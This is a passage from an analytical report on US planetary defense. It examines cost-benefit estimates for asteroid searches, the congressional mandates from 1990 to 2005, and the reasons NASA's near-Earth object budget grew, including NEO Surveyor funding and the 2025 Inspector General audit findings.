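This figure is too high, mainly because the team valued every tsunami casualty as a death, although it expected only about a tenth of them to die. The recommended search would spare about 140 people a year from flooding, a benefit the team valued at $238 million. If 14 of them would have died and all 140 would have lost property, the benefit is closer to $36 million.

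Excluding tsunamis, the search would prevent about 88 deaths a year from global effects and 46 from blasts on land. Preventing these 134 deaths is worth about $228 million a year. The team thought it had overestimated the remaining risk from large asteroids, perhaps by a factor of two or three, because it had assumed that existing surveys would not improve after 2003. Dividing the 88 deaths by two or three lowers the total to between 75 and 90 a year.

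The National Research Council's 2010 estimate of 91 deaths a year leads to a similar result. Preventing 90 percent of them would save 82 lives a year, worth $139 million, so a $397 million system would repay its cost after about three years of full benefits. The return is much lower than in the team's tables, but still high for a public programme.

The 140-metre target depends more on the tsunami estimate than the overall case for searching does. A 140-metre catalogue would include nearly all the asteroids that contributed most to that estimate. But asteroids smaller than 140 metres accounted for about 30 of the 51 expected deaths a year from land impacts. The recommended search would find only about half of the objects down to 50 metres, so if tsunamis were excluded, it would fall well short of removing 90 percent of the risk. The team called its target robust because it held for the low,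 middle and high estimates, but all three included tsunamis.

### Whose lives count, and when

The worldwide value of a life is low because most people earn less than Americans. Economists who scale the value by income argue that it should reflect what people would choose to spend on their own safety, given everything else they need, since a poor country could harm its citizens by spending on small risks as if it were rich. That argument is weaker here because the United States was going to pay for the search. Its spending would protect a Kenyan and an American equally well, and it is hard to see why a lower Kenyan income should make the protection worth less.

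The team avoided part of this problem by using one worldwide average value for everyone. It also calculated the benefit using the American value for every casualty in the world, which makes it about four and a half times as large. The worldwide average is therefore the cautious choice for testing whether the search is worth its cost.

An agency that counted only benefits to US residents would have a much weaker case for a search than the team presented. Americans are a little under 5 percent of the world's population, so they would account for about 4 of the 82 deaths a year that a search could prevent by the 2010 estimate. At American values for life and lost output, preventing those 4 deaths would be worth about $29 million a year.

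A dollar today can earn interest, so analysts usually discount future benefits, reducing their value by some percentage for every year of delay. The team wrote that benefits in the distant future would have a much smaller present value, but its spreadsheet corrected only for inflation, at 2.9 percent a year. After the survey ends, the one-metre telescope in the example provides $69.5 million in benefits every year in constant dollars, so a death prevented in 2107 counts as much as one prevented in 2018. Some philosophers would defend this, since a death is no less bad for happening later. But government analysts normally do discount, and the lack of discounting explains why the team's hundred-year returns are so large.

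The table below applies real discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which US agencies commonly use. To be cautious, it leaves out any benefit from warnings and counts no benefit from the search for the first 15 years, followed by 100 years of full benefits. The most expensive system in the recommended range cost $0.4 billion.

| Prevented per year | Whose lives, and at what value | Yearly benefit | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
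|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 casualties (2003 headline) | Everyone, $1.6 million | $458 million | $9.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 134 deaths (2003, no tsunamis) | Everyone, $1.6 million | $228 million | $4.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 82 deaths (2010 estimate) | Everyone, $1.6 million | $139 million | $2.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 82 deaths (2010 estimate) | Everyone, $0.5 million | $49 million | $1.0 billion | $0.25 billion |
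| 4 deaths (2010 estimate) | US residents, $6.96 million | $29 million | $0.6 billion | $0.15 billion |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the search is worth its cost in every row. At 7 percent, it isn't worth its cost if the analysis uses the team's lowest value for a life or counts only American lives. These results assume that every deflection succeeds.

### What the telescopes turned out to cost

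The costs were meant to be the easy part. The team thought it could estimate them "in a relatively straightforward manner", whereas the benefits depended on very uncertain estimates of the hazard. When Stokes and colleagues priced similar space telescopes for NASA in 2017, however, the estimates had risen to about three to five times the earlier ones, even after inflation:

| Telescope | 2003 estimate (in 2017 dollars) | 2017 estimate |
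|---|---|---|
| 1 m, low Earth orbit | About $320 million | $935 million |
| 1 m, beyond Earth at the L2 point | About $380 million | $1,137 million |
| 0.5 m, Venus-like orbit | About $440 million | $1,539 million |
| 1 m, Venus-like orbit | About $470 million | $2,187 million |

Both sets of estimates include ten years of operation and a reserve. Venus-like orbits, which had looked best for finishing the search within ten years, became especially expensive, partly because of the cost of sending data back from so far away.

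The price rose again when NASA decided to build a telescope. NEO Surveyor is an infrared telescope with a mirror about half a metre across, designed to work at L1, a point between Earth and the Sun. In 2017 the estimate for a telescope of that kind was $766 million, including ten years of operation. When NASA approved construction in December 2022, it committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion, excluding operating costs. Inflation explains some of the difference, but the 2003 range of $236 million to $397 million was far below what Congress would have to pay.

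### How the 2017 update changed the result

Stokes and colleagues repeated the analysis with new values. They took the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $10.4 million in 2017 dollars, and set the worldwide value at 20 percent of it, or $2.08 million. They based that percentage on studies of many countries rather than on income alone. Adjusted for inflation, the new worldwide value was slightly lower than the 2003 value.

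The estimate of property damage changed much more. The 2003 method would have given about $210,000 of damage per death. The new team used a database of nearly 5,000 natural disasters from 2004 to 2013, which together caused over $1.6 trillion of damage and more than a million deaths, and arrived at $1.77 million per death, about eight times as much. The team also counted each injury as a fraction of a death, depending on the strength of the blast. A serious injury counted for about a tenth of a death and a critical one for about six-tenths.

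With these values, the 180 casualties a year that the team expected from undiscovered asteroids amounted to an annual loss of about $757 million. A search that reached the 140-metre goal would reduce casualties to fewer than 80 a year and cost $750 million to $2 billion over 9 to 25 years. The team concluded that the benefits well exceeded the costs. Preventing 100 casualties a year would be worth roughly $420 million a year. Under the cautious assumptions above, the present value of that benefit would be about $8.5 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $2.2 billion at 7 percent. At the higher rate, the most expensive systems would only just repay their cost.

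The source of the benefit had also changed. The 2003 team had designed its search around asteroids too small to cause a global catastrophe, and by 2017 these made up only about 5 percent of the risk, or roughly $38 million a year. Removing 90 percent of that would be worth $34 million a year, with a present value of about $690 million at a 3 percent discount rate, which is less than the cheapest system would cost. On these figures, a 140-metre search pays for itself because the same telescope would also find most of the few large asteroids still undiscovered. A government could accept that as a reason to build it, but would then have to consider how many of the large ones existing telescopes would find anyway.

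The 2017 team also defined the benefit of a search more carefully, as reducing uncertainty about the hazard over the next 100 years, and left deflection out of the study. This definition more accurately describes what astronomers do when they find that an asteroid will miss. But the team still valued each expected casualty removed from the estimate as if it were a casualty prevented.

Reitsema (2017), in *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat*, objected to the method itself, arguing that averages over very long periods do not describe how people respond to disasters. He was a mission director at the B612 Asteroid Institute, part of a private foundation that promotes asteroid detection. He argued that an impact only slightly larger than the Chelyabinsk airburst, if it hit a populous area, could cause a public reaction that could not be predicted from any value per life. He wanted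 surveys to look for objects as small as 30 metres, of which there are more than a million.

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small, separate risks, so it may understate how much they would pay to avoid losing a whole city at once. The 2003 team had acknowledged that the benefit included political and emotional considerations. But Reitsema did not say how much extra weight such a disaster should have, and without a figure his argument could justify almost any budget. He also had a stake in the answer, because his institute was designing small satellites to find asteroids of the size that the NASA analysis had treated as a lesser threat.

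## What Congress ordered and the reasons it gave

The NASA team finished its cost-benefit analysis in 2003, thirteen years after a House committee first told the agency to do something about asteroids. Four decisions shaped the search, and only the last of them came after the analysis:

| Year | Who acted | What they called for | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | House science committee | Two studies, on finding and on deflecting asteroids | Committee report |
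| 1994 | House science committee | A catalogue of objects over 1 km within a decade | Committee report |
| 1998 | NASA | 90% of objects over 1 km within ten years | Agency plan |
| 2005 | Congress | 90% of objects of 140 m or more within 15 years | Statute |

A committee writes a report to explain a bill to the rest of the House. Instructions in the report do not bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee oversees their work.

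### The House committee's statement of 1990

In March 1989 an asteroid about half a kilometre wide passed within 700,000 kilometres of Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Near-Earth Objects* (2007), a briefing paper for a later hearing. The AIAA responded with its 1990 call for a search, which it took to the House science committee.

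The committee replied in its report on a bill to authorize NASA's programmes. It wrote that the chances of a large asteroid striking Earth were "extremely small" but the consequences would be "extremely large", so it was "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare for it. It added that the technology to detect such asteroids and prevent a collision already existed.

This statement dates from 1990, though later sources often date it to 1991, including Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, and NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008). The Congressional Record's index entry on *Space Sciences* shows that the committee filed its report on the bill on 26 September 1990. In November 1990, Congress enacted a different NASA bill, the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), but NASA carried out the committee's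 instruction anyway.

The committee gave its reason without a figure for the chance of an impact or the number of deaths. It could have used one, since the AIAA had compared the risk to that of an airplane trip, and the astronomer Fletcher Watson had estimated the impact rate as early as 1941 from the first three asteroids known to approach Earth. But words were probably enough to justify two inexpensive workshops, because a small chance of an enormous loss is a fair reason to find out more.

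Congress could not have used the same words to set a budget, because they do not distinguish a hazard that deserves a million dollars a year from one that deserves a billion. They would also fit any imagined disaster that was large enough. The committee's claim about technology narrows the argument somewhat, since preparation is prudent only where it can help, but nobody had yet deflected an asteroid.

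The committee had also decided before the studies began that it was "imperative" to find asteroids much faster. It asked the workshop on detection to specify the equipment, schedule and costs, but not to consider whether a larger search was worth the money.

### The workshops and the one-kilometre target

The detection workshop, chaired by Morrison, brought together 24 people from four continents. They met three times in 1991 and reported in 1992 that objects larger than a kilometre posed the greatest risk. They proposed a network of telescopes with mirrors of at least two metres, and wrote that a survey with these telescopes could remove at least 75 percent of the hazard. The estimate of about a thousand deaths a year also dates from this report, after the committee's first order and before its next one.

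A House subcommittee heard the results in March 1993, but little happened until fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994. That year the House science committee directed NASA to work with the Defense Department and other countries' space agencies to catalogue objects larger than a kilometre within a decade. The committee apparently gave the same reason as in 1990, since NASA's web page of congressional statements lists the same wording for both years.

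The size limit did come from the scientists' work. Edward Weiler, then NASA's head of space science, later told Congress in testimony published by SpaceRef that researchers had chosen one kilometre after long discussion of how large an object would have to be to threaten civilization. So although the committee justified the 1994 order in words, the size limit it set was based on an estimate.

NASA asked Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to lead a group that would plan how to carry out the order. *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998) describes the group's June 1995 report, to which Chapman contributed as a consultant. The group wanted to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids and short-period comets larger than a kilometre within 15 years, or within 10 if the Air Force and other countries helped. It proposed two new telescopes with two-metre mirrors.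 Starting up would cost $24 million over five years, and running the survey would cost about $3.5 million a year after that, for a total of about $60 million.

A crude calculation would have strongly favoured this plan. Finding 90 percent of the asteroids behind a thousand expected deaths a year would, if deflection worked, prevent about 900 of those deaths. At the worldwide value of $1.6 million per life that the NASA team used in 2003, preventing them would be worth about $1.4 billion a year. NASA did not fund the plan. Three years later, Chapman told Congress that astronomers would need nearly a century to reach the goal at their current rate, and that Spacewatch, one of the main searches, got only about a quarter of its money from NASA.

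### The 1998 goal and the hearing behind it

In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that an asteroid a mile wide might hit Earth in 2028. Astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. On 21 May the House space subcommittee held a hearing called "Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities", where NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years. Chapman called this goal an "as-yet-unfunded" part of the agency's strategic plan. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* (1998), a NASA scientist called the goal "technically doable" and said the agency was still looking for money.

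Carl Pilcher, speaking for NASA, told the subcommittee that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing. This implies an earlier budget of about $1.5 million. Pilcher also said that NASA would not build the telescopes Shoemaker's group had wanted, because upgrades to existing ones would be enough.

Competition for research money helps explain why the sum was so small. Agencies that fund science usually ask researchers to judge which proposals would teach them most, and a search for every object above a certain size does not do well by that standard. In testimony published by SpaceRef, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American astronomy, told Congress that its best-rated proposals on near-Earth objects were about what the objects are made of and how they formed. A search intended to protect the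 public would therefore need money set aside for it.

Chapman gave the members a table of the chances that an American would die from various causes:

| Hazard | Lifetime odds of dying from it |
|---|---|
| Road accident | 1 in 100 |
| Fire | 1 in 800 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 20,000 |
| Air crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Flooding | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |

Lifetime odds of 1 in 20,000 would mean about 4,000 deaths a year worldwide. The 2003 team's total of about 1,250 casualties a year, before any search, would have put the odds nearer 1 in 70,000, slightly below those for tornadoes. Chapman also put the number of kilometre-sized asteroids at 2,000 or more, about twice the later estimates. The hazard therefore seemed several times larger to the members than it did five years later, although it would have stayed on the list either way.

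Merrill Cook, a Utah Republican, is the only member who cites the odds in NASA's memo. He remarked that asteroids and airplane crashes were equally likely to kill a person. George Brown, a California Democrat who had pressed the issue for years, repeated the 1990 reasoning that the risk was small but the consequences might be catastrophic. Ralph Hall of Texas asked whether it would take a calamity for anyone to take the subject seriously. He also called the hearing a waste of time unless it led to action, and said that if money was needed, members had to know how much.

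Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, compared budgets rather than risks. He complained that NASA could find $50 million for a project favoured by the Vice President to send pictures of Earth into people's homes, but not a few million for asteroids. He also suggested moving money to asteroids from Mission to Planet Earth, a $1.4 billion programme that studied the climate among other things. By Boslough's later figures, a climate catastrophe was tens of thousands of times more likely than an asteroid catastrophe, so this would have moved money from the larger hazard to the smaller one.

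Rohrabacher and Hall asked each witness for a two-page action plan. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, Chapman (1998) took the subcommittee's consensus to be that NASA should meet the goal it had just adopted. So Congress had pressed for the 1998 goal without writing it into law. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the hearing that the funding was a third to a half too low, but the programme did better than he expected. By 2010 astronomers had found about 85 percent of the large asteroids, partly because there were only half as many as Chapman had thought.

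### Fire insurance and the royal flush

The subcommittee returned to the subject in October 2002, when astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids and the question was whether to look for smaller ones. Chapman had said in 1998 that an impact capable of threatening civilization was more likely than a royal flush in the next poker hand. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), shows that Rohrabacher remembered this as a comparison with a person's chance of being killed by an asteroid. He said in his spoken remarks that this chance was probably no greater than that of a royal flush, but his written statement said it was greater. Anthony Weiner of New York said that if Hollywood could put $100 million into a summer film, Congress could give NASA the means to guard against a real impact, SpaceNews reported.

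Morrison used the fire insurance comparison in his testimony eight years before the National Research Council did. In his written statement, he also gave the annual risk of one in a million, but argued that "we do not need precise estimates" of how often impacts occur or what they would do. He reasoned that if a large asteroid is on its way, astronomers can find it and predict the impact decades ahead, so the practical task is to look.

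This is a good reason to start looking, since one complete search settles the matter for large asteroids for a long time, but it is a poor guide to how far the search should go. Smaller asteroids are much more numerous but each does less harm, and at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. Morrison accepted this, writing that how far to go depended on costs and benefits. He told the members that any move to smaller asteroids should wait for a careful study of the risk, which to his knowledge nobody had done. He said that choosing between asteroids and other natural hazards was a job for people like them.

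Joseph Burns, a Cornell astronomer, told the subcommittee that a 300-metre object had a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years, according to SpaceNews. The National Academies had combined that probability with a toll of 100,000 deaths, assuming ten people per square kilometre, which gives 10 expected deaths a year. The probability now looks about seven times too high, since such an impact happens once every 70,000 years according to the 2024 exercise handout.

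Weiler told the subcommittee that extending the search was "premature", and that NASA should have no part in a search for smaller objects unless that search had to be done from space. NASA then commissioned the study that Morrison had asked for, and the study team published the 140-metre recommendation in 2003.

### The George E. Brown, Jr. Act

Rohrabacher introduced a bill for a wider search in June 2004 and again in March 2005, naming it after Brown, who had died. The House Committee on Science called near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat" in its report on the bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005). It noted that press accounts of close passes had raised public awareness, and it summarized the 2002 hearing, which had taken place before the NASA team reported. In explaining why the country needed the bill, the committee did not cite the team's figure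 of 300 casualties a year or its comparison of costs and benefits.

Rohrabacher's own statement began with an asteroid that astronomers had discovered the previous December. It was 350 yards across and due to pass Earth in 2029 at less than a tenth of the distance to the Moon. He wrote that such an object could flatten an area the size of Texas. He wanted to study any threat that could wreak havoc on the world and, if possible, prevent it. This principle goes further than the committee's reasoning in 1990, because he mentioned neither probability nor cost. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, without amendment, at a meeting called mainly to consider a bill on the federal weather and ocean agency.

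The House bill set the limit at 100 metres, and the final Act set it at 140. The change more than halved the number of near-Earth asteroids covered, from about 213,000 to about 96,000 by the 2003 team's formula. The new limit matched the team's recommendation and probably came from its analysis, but the reasons the House committee gave in public were qualitative arguments and a near miss.

The bill authorized Congress to appropriate $20 million in each of two years. The total, $40 million for a task meant to take 15 years, was about a sixth of the cost of the cheapest search the 2003 team had recommended.

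### NASA's reply and the missed deadline

President Bush signed the Act on 30 December 2005, which set the deadline at the end of 2020. Congress required NASA to report within a year on its options, recommend one and propose a budget. The agency sent its report in March 2007. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) has these results for potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres:

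| Option | Found by the end of 2020 | Year of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Share telescopes that other agencies planned to build | 83% | 2026 |
| Build a telescope on the ground for this purpose | 85% | 2024 |
| Put an infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit | 89% | 2021 |
| Share the planned telescopes and build one for this purpose | At least 90% | 2020 or earlier |

NASA proposed limiting the goal to potentially hazardous objects, which would have cut the search from about 100,000 objects to about 20,000. This would have given up little protection, since those objects account for nearly all the impacts. But the agency did not choose an option or give Congress a cost. It recommended continuing the existing search, with help from other agencies' telescopes where possible, and explained that "due to current budget constraints, NASA cannot initiate a new program at this time." The existing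 search had a budget of $4.1 million a year, and at that rate the cheapest system in the 2003 team's recommended range would have taken nearly sixty years to pay for.

Experts disagreed about the cost. NASA estimated at least $800 million, according to eWeek's *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery*. In notes on a copy of NASA's report that July, Chapman wrote that specialists in sky surveys thought a 15-year search starting in 2008 could find 90 percent of the objects for about $150 million. The team planning the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope offered to do the job in 12 years for about $125 million, but only if somebody else paid for the telescope, which the National Science Foundation had not yet approved. The telescope, now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, released its first images in 2025.

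Astronomers had found about a third of the objects when the 2020 deadline passed. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a House hearing in May 2025 that they had missed it because they lacked sensitive enough telescopes. The Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) summarizes her testimony. Her explanation fits the National Academies' conclusion that Congress had not provided enough money, since more money would have paid for the telescopes.

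NASA's August 2025 count put the share found at about 45 percent. That share had risen by roughly three percentage points a year since 2021, so it is probably a little under half in late 2026. Even the option that relied on other agencies' telescopes was supposed to have reached 90 percent by now.

### What Congress has asked for since 2007

Congress did not lower the goal. It asked NASA to report on a medium-sized space mission to find objects of 140 metres or more, and it asked the National Academies how best to complete the survey, which led to the 2010 study. Within five weeks of the Chelyabinsk airburst in 2013, the House science committee held the first of two hearings, published as *Threats from Space* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2013). In the NASA authorization within the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, Congress told the agency to keep developing NEO Surveyor to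 meet the 2005 goal.

Mainzer expected NEO Surveyor to reach 90 percent within 10 to 12 years. If it launched in 2028, the year the subcommittee's chairman gave, it would reach that level between 2038 and 2040, nearly two decades after the deadline.

In 1998 Chapman had offered an estimate of expected deaths per year, but the members who spoke in 2025 cited a shortfall against a legal target. Brian Babin of Texas, who chaired the full committee, said that the 2005 law called for cataloguing 90 percent of the asteroids it covered and that astronomers had catalogued only 44 percent. He also cited Chelyabinsk and a newly found asteroid that had briefly seemed to have a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The shortfall is easier to explain to voters than expected deaths per year, and it does not depend on anyone's guess about when an impact becomes a global catastrophe. But it shows only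 how much of the search remains, and judging whether the rest is worth finding still requires estimates like Chapman's.

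## What made the planetary defense budget grow

When Congress set the 140-metre goal in 2005, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on near-Earth objects. By 2024 its planetary defense budget was nearly $300 million. The table shows funding by US fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ millions) | DART and NEO Surveyor | Searching, tracking and other work |
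|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | – | 3.3 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | – | 5.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | – | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 60 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 | 59 |
| 2023 | 137.8 | At least 90 | At most 48 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2025 | No breakdown | No breakdown | About 41 |
| 2026 (request) | 304.2 | 266.3 | 38.0 |
| 2027 (House committee) | Not specified | At least 283.7 | Not specified |

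Casey Dreier compiled the figures up to 2019 from NASA's budget documents in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). He is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration. The 2023 total comes from his later update, and the figures for 2024 and 2026 come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). NASA gave no breakdown for 2025, when Congress kept the agency's total almost unchanged under a full-year stopgap law.

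The budget grew about fortyfold between 2008 and 2023, or about thirtyfold after inflation. Nearly all the growth after 2014 paid for two spacecraft, DART and NEO Surveyor. NASA had about $41 million for everything else in both 2014 and 2024, which bought about a quarter less in 2024 because of inflation.

### The budget and the estimates of expected deaths

The estimated danger did not grow in step with the budget. The estimates fell from about 300 casualties a year in 2003 to 91 deaths a year in 2010, then rose to 180 casualties a year in 2017. Much of that rise came from a change of method, and it was small compared with the budget's tenfold growth over the same period. NASA first requested a large increase in early 2010, when the estimate was at its lowest.

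It could make sense for the budget to grow while the hazard shrank. If the 2003 analysis was right, a search was worth far more than NASA was spending on it, and the later increases brought the budget closer to a level that had been justified all along. From 2008 to 2017 NASA spent about $252 million in total on planetary defense, roughly the price of the cheapest search system the 2003 team had recommended, before allowing for inflation. The estimates could have supported a larger budget in any year after 2003, so they cannot explain why the money arrived when it did.

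### Dreier's explanation

Dreier reasoned that the arguments for a search had not changed since 2005, so the growth must have had a political cause, which he traced to NASA's other programmes.

In 2009 a committee reviewing human spaceflight for the Obama administration concluded that NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon was unsustainable. It suggested other destinations, including a near-Earth asteroid. In its next budget request, for 2011, the administration proposed cancelling the Moon programme and asked for $20.8 million for near-Earth object observations, up from $3.8 million the year before. NASA told Congress that the objects it found "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system." Later in 2010 the administration directed NASA to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025.

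The request for 2014 doubled the amount again, to $40.5 million. It also introduced the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it told Congress that a larger search would help.

The next large increase paid for DART, NASA's test of deflecting an asteroid. Congress funded the project in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it. The Applied Physics Laboratory, a Johns Hopkins University research centre in Maryland, managed DART. The laboratory was finishing a probe to the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next. Dreier thought Congress's sudden interest probably came from the laboratory's need for work. In 2023 he added that the laboratory had courted both legislators and NASA officials. The project also included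 technology from NASA centres, which gave those centres a reason to support it.

According to Dreier, near misses and laws had much less effect on spending. Congress or its committees gave NASA new instructions after the close pass of 1989, a comet's collision with Jupiter and the discovery of the asteroid Rohrabacher described, yet the annual budget stayed near $4 million through the 2000s. Dreier advised supporters of planetary defense to present it as a solution to problems officials already had.

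### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence for what caused the first two increases is their timing and the reasons NASA gave. Agencies usually list every reason for funding that might appeal to Congress, so a stated reason may not have been the decisive one. NASA also cited the National Research Council's 2010 report in its 2011 budget request. Dreier credits the Council with helping to lay the scientific and policy foundations for the increase, partly because it gave examples of what larger budgets would buy.

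It is harder to say whether the Council's report caused the increase. The report and the budget request both came out in early 2010, so officials must have settled most of the request before the report was public. They may have known its conclusions in advance, since they referred to it. The report most likely helped NASA defend the request and decide how to use the extra money, once the administration had become interested in asteroids for another reason.

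Dreier also uses timing to rule out the Chelyabinsk airburst as the cause of the 2014 increase, because the White House had already finalized its 2014 budget request when the asteroid exploded in February 2013. This is convincing for 2014, but it leaves open whether Chelyabinsk affected later budgets. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* (2022), a SpacePolicyOnline article, attributes the increase in search funding to the Obama administration's astronaut plans but says Chelyabinsk "galvanized interest" in the threat.

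Spending on the search stayed between $40 million and $44 million from 2014 to 2017, then fell to $35 million in 2018, so Chelyabinsk does not appear to have persuaded Congress to pay for a better search. Any effect it had on the budget probably came through DART, which members of Congress may have found easier to support after an asteroid had injured more than a thousand people. The budget figures are not enough to separate that effect from the influence of the Maryland laboratory's interests.

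The end of the human spaceflight plan is a better test. The Trump administration dropped the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017 and turned back to the Moon. If the search had depended entirely on astronauts needing an asteroid, its budget should have fallen back towards $4 million. Instead, it dipped for a year and then rose to $59 million in 2019. By then NASA had given planetary defense its own office, in 2016, and its own budget line, in 2018. The spaceflight plan may explain how the search first got its money, but something else kept it funded, perhaps only the habit of renewing an established programme.

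Dreier's figures also show that Congress played a larger part than he suggested in 2023, when he concluded that the growth had come mainly from NASA's own requests. For 2011 NASA asked for $20.8 million and received $7.8 million, so a request was not always enough. Congress then provided more than the administration requested for three years in a row, by $10 million in 2017, $26 million in 2018 and $7 million in 2019.

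Dreier, an analyst at an advocacy group, supports his budget figures much better than his account of why Congress increased the budget. The figures come from public documents that anyone can check. He also had little reason to slant his conclusion in this direction. His group, the Planetary Society, counts defending Earth among its three main purposes, so it would have suited him better to report that the safety argument had won. But he hedged his claim about the Maryland laboratory with "likely" and cited no testimony from the members of Congress who added the money. With only three or four increases to study and no similar agency for comparison, he could show that neither the estimates nor the laws set the timing, but he could not measure how much each of the other causes contributed.

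This matters because the argument from precedent relies on what the government did. If Dreier is mostly right, the spending is weak evidence that officials weighed an unprecedented catastrophe and decided to pay to prevent it. They still paid without waiting for a disaster, which is all that the argument's third step requires. But the history of the asteroid budget gives advocates little reason to expect that a good risk estimate will bring in money for another hazard.

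### How NEO Surveyor got its money

NEO Surveyor began as the Near-Earth Object Camera, a proposal to NASA's Discovery programme, in which planetary missions costing roughly $500 million to $1 billion compete for selection. Dreier found that it was submitted more than once, reached the final round and received money for further study, but was never selected. He concluded that a mission whose main purpose was safety could not compete with missions designed for science.

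NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, came to a similar view. Its report, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), classed planetary defense as applied science, because it serves a practical goal, and found that this had put it at a disadvantage in a division devoted to exploration. The report cited both a 2019 National Academies study and a group of scientists who advise NASA on asteroids and other small bodies. That group had linked NEO Surveyor's failure to win selection to a belief among researchers that planetary defense was not valuable science. The auditors' agreement is stronger evidence for Dreier's account than his own repetition of it, because they do not campaign for the mission.

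The 2019 study endorsed a space-based infrared telescope, and Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, supported it. In September 2019 NASA took the project out of the competition and began developing it as a planetary defense mission. In this case an expert study seems to have helped release money, although a powerful supporter and a budget line were also needed.

The budget line did not guarantee steady funding. NASA gave the project less than it had requested in 2021. In early 2022 the agency planned to spend $174.2 million on it the following year, but in March it asked Congress for only $39.9 million and proposed delaying the launch by two years. Mainzer, who led the project, told SpacePolicyOnline that the cut was "a complete shock" and that there were no technical problems. Pam Melroy, NASA's deputy administrator, said the agency had to set priorities. Its planetary science division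 was also paying for a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa and a plan to bring rocks back from Mars.

The Planetary Society and the National Space Society, another advocacy group, wrote jointly to the House Appropriations Committee that June. Within two weeks the committee had approved $94.9 million for the telescope and told NASA to launch it by 2027. The project eventually received $90 million. The letter may have helped, but the committee had already shown its interest by directing NASA to spend at least $143.3 million on the telescope for 2022.

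Underfunding the mission raised its total cost. According to NASA OIG, funding constraints forced NASA to replan the mission in 2022, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected lifetime cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because the first figure was a preliminary estimate and such estimates often grow. But NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project, had to renegotiate contracts for the telescope and spacecraft because of the delay, and this added $136 million. That is more than the $84 million by which the 2023 budget fell short of the plan.

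The delay also postponed the benefits. Based on the 2017 team's figures, completing the search for asteroids at least 140 metres wide would be worth roughly $420 million a year if every deflection succeeded. If officials had set the budget by expected deaths, they would have had a strong reason to keep the launch on schedule.

The funding then recovered. The Biden administration asked for $209.7 million for 2024, according to the Planetary Society's briefing for volunteers, *Day of Action Deep Prep*, and NASA's final spending plan for that year gave the project $255.7 million.

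The 2005 Act contributed to this fifteen years after it passed. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended that NASA ask Congress for enough money to finish the 140-metre search the Act required. NASA agreed, and the auditors reported that it later committed funding to the telescope. As Dreier says, the Act brought in no money at first, but it gave auditors and members of Congress a target they could hold NASA to, and they were still using it when a suitable project came along.

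### The Inspector General's findings in 2025

A June 2025 audit by NASA OIG found that astronomers knew of about 45 percent of 140-metre objects in April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014. NASA had also changed an asteroid's orbit and set up procedures for notifying the White House, Congress and other federal agencies of a possible impact.

As of May 2025, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several part-time staff. It was supposed to oversee 42 tasks under NASA's planetary defense strategy. Two internal studies in 2023 had already identified problems with its staffing and structure. One was never released because of expected resistance from NASA's leaders, and officials told the auditors that neither study had led to changes.

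The larger budget had done little for the telescopes already in use. Those that NASA relied on for its searches were more than 21 years old on average, and one observatory needed to replace two ageing cameras. Astronomers found nearly 500 objects of 140 metres or more in 2014 and about 400 in 2024, although the planetary defense budget had grown sevenfold in between. The decline may mean little, because weather and repairs affect the count from year to year. But the extra spending had not yet increased the rate of discovery, because most of it was paying for a deflection test and a telescope that had not launched.

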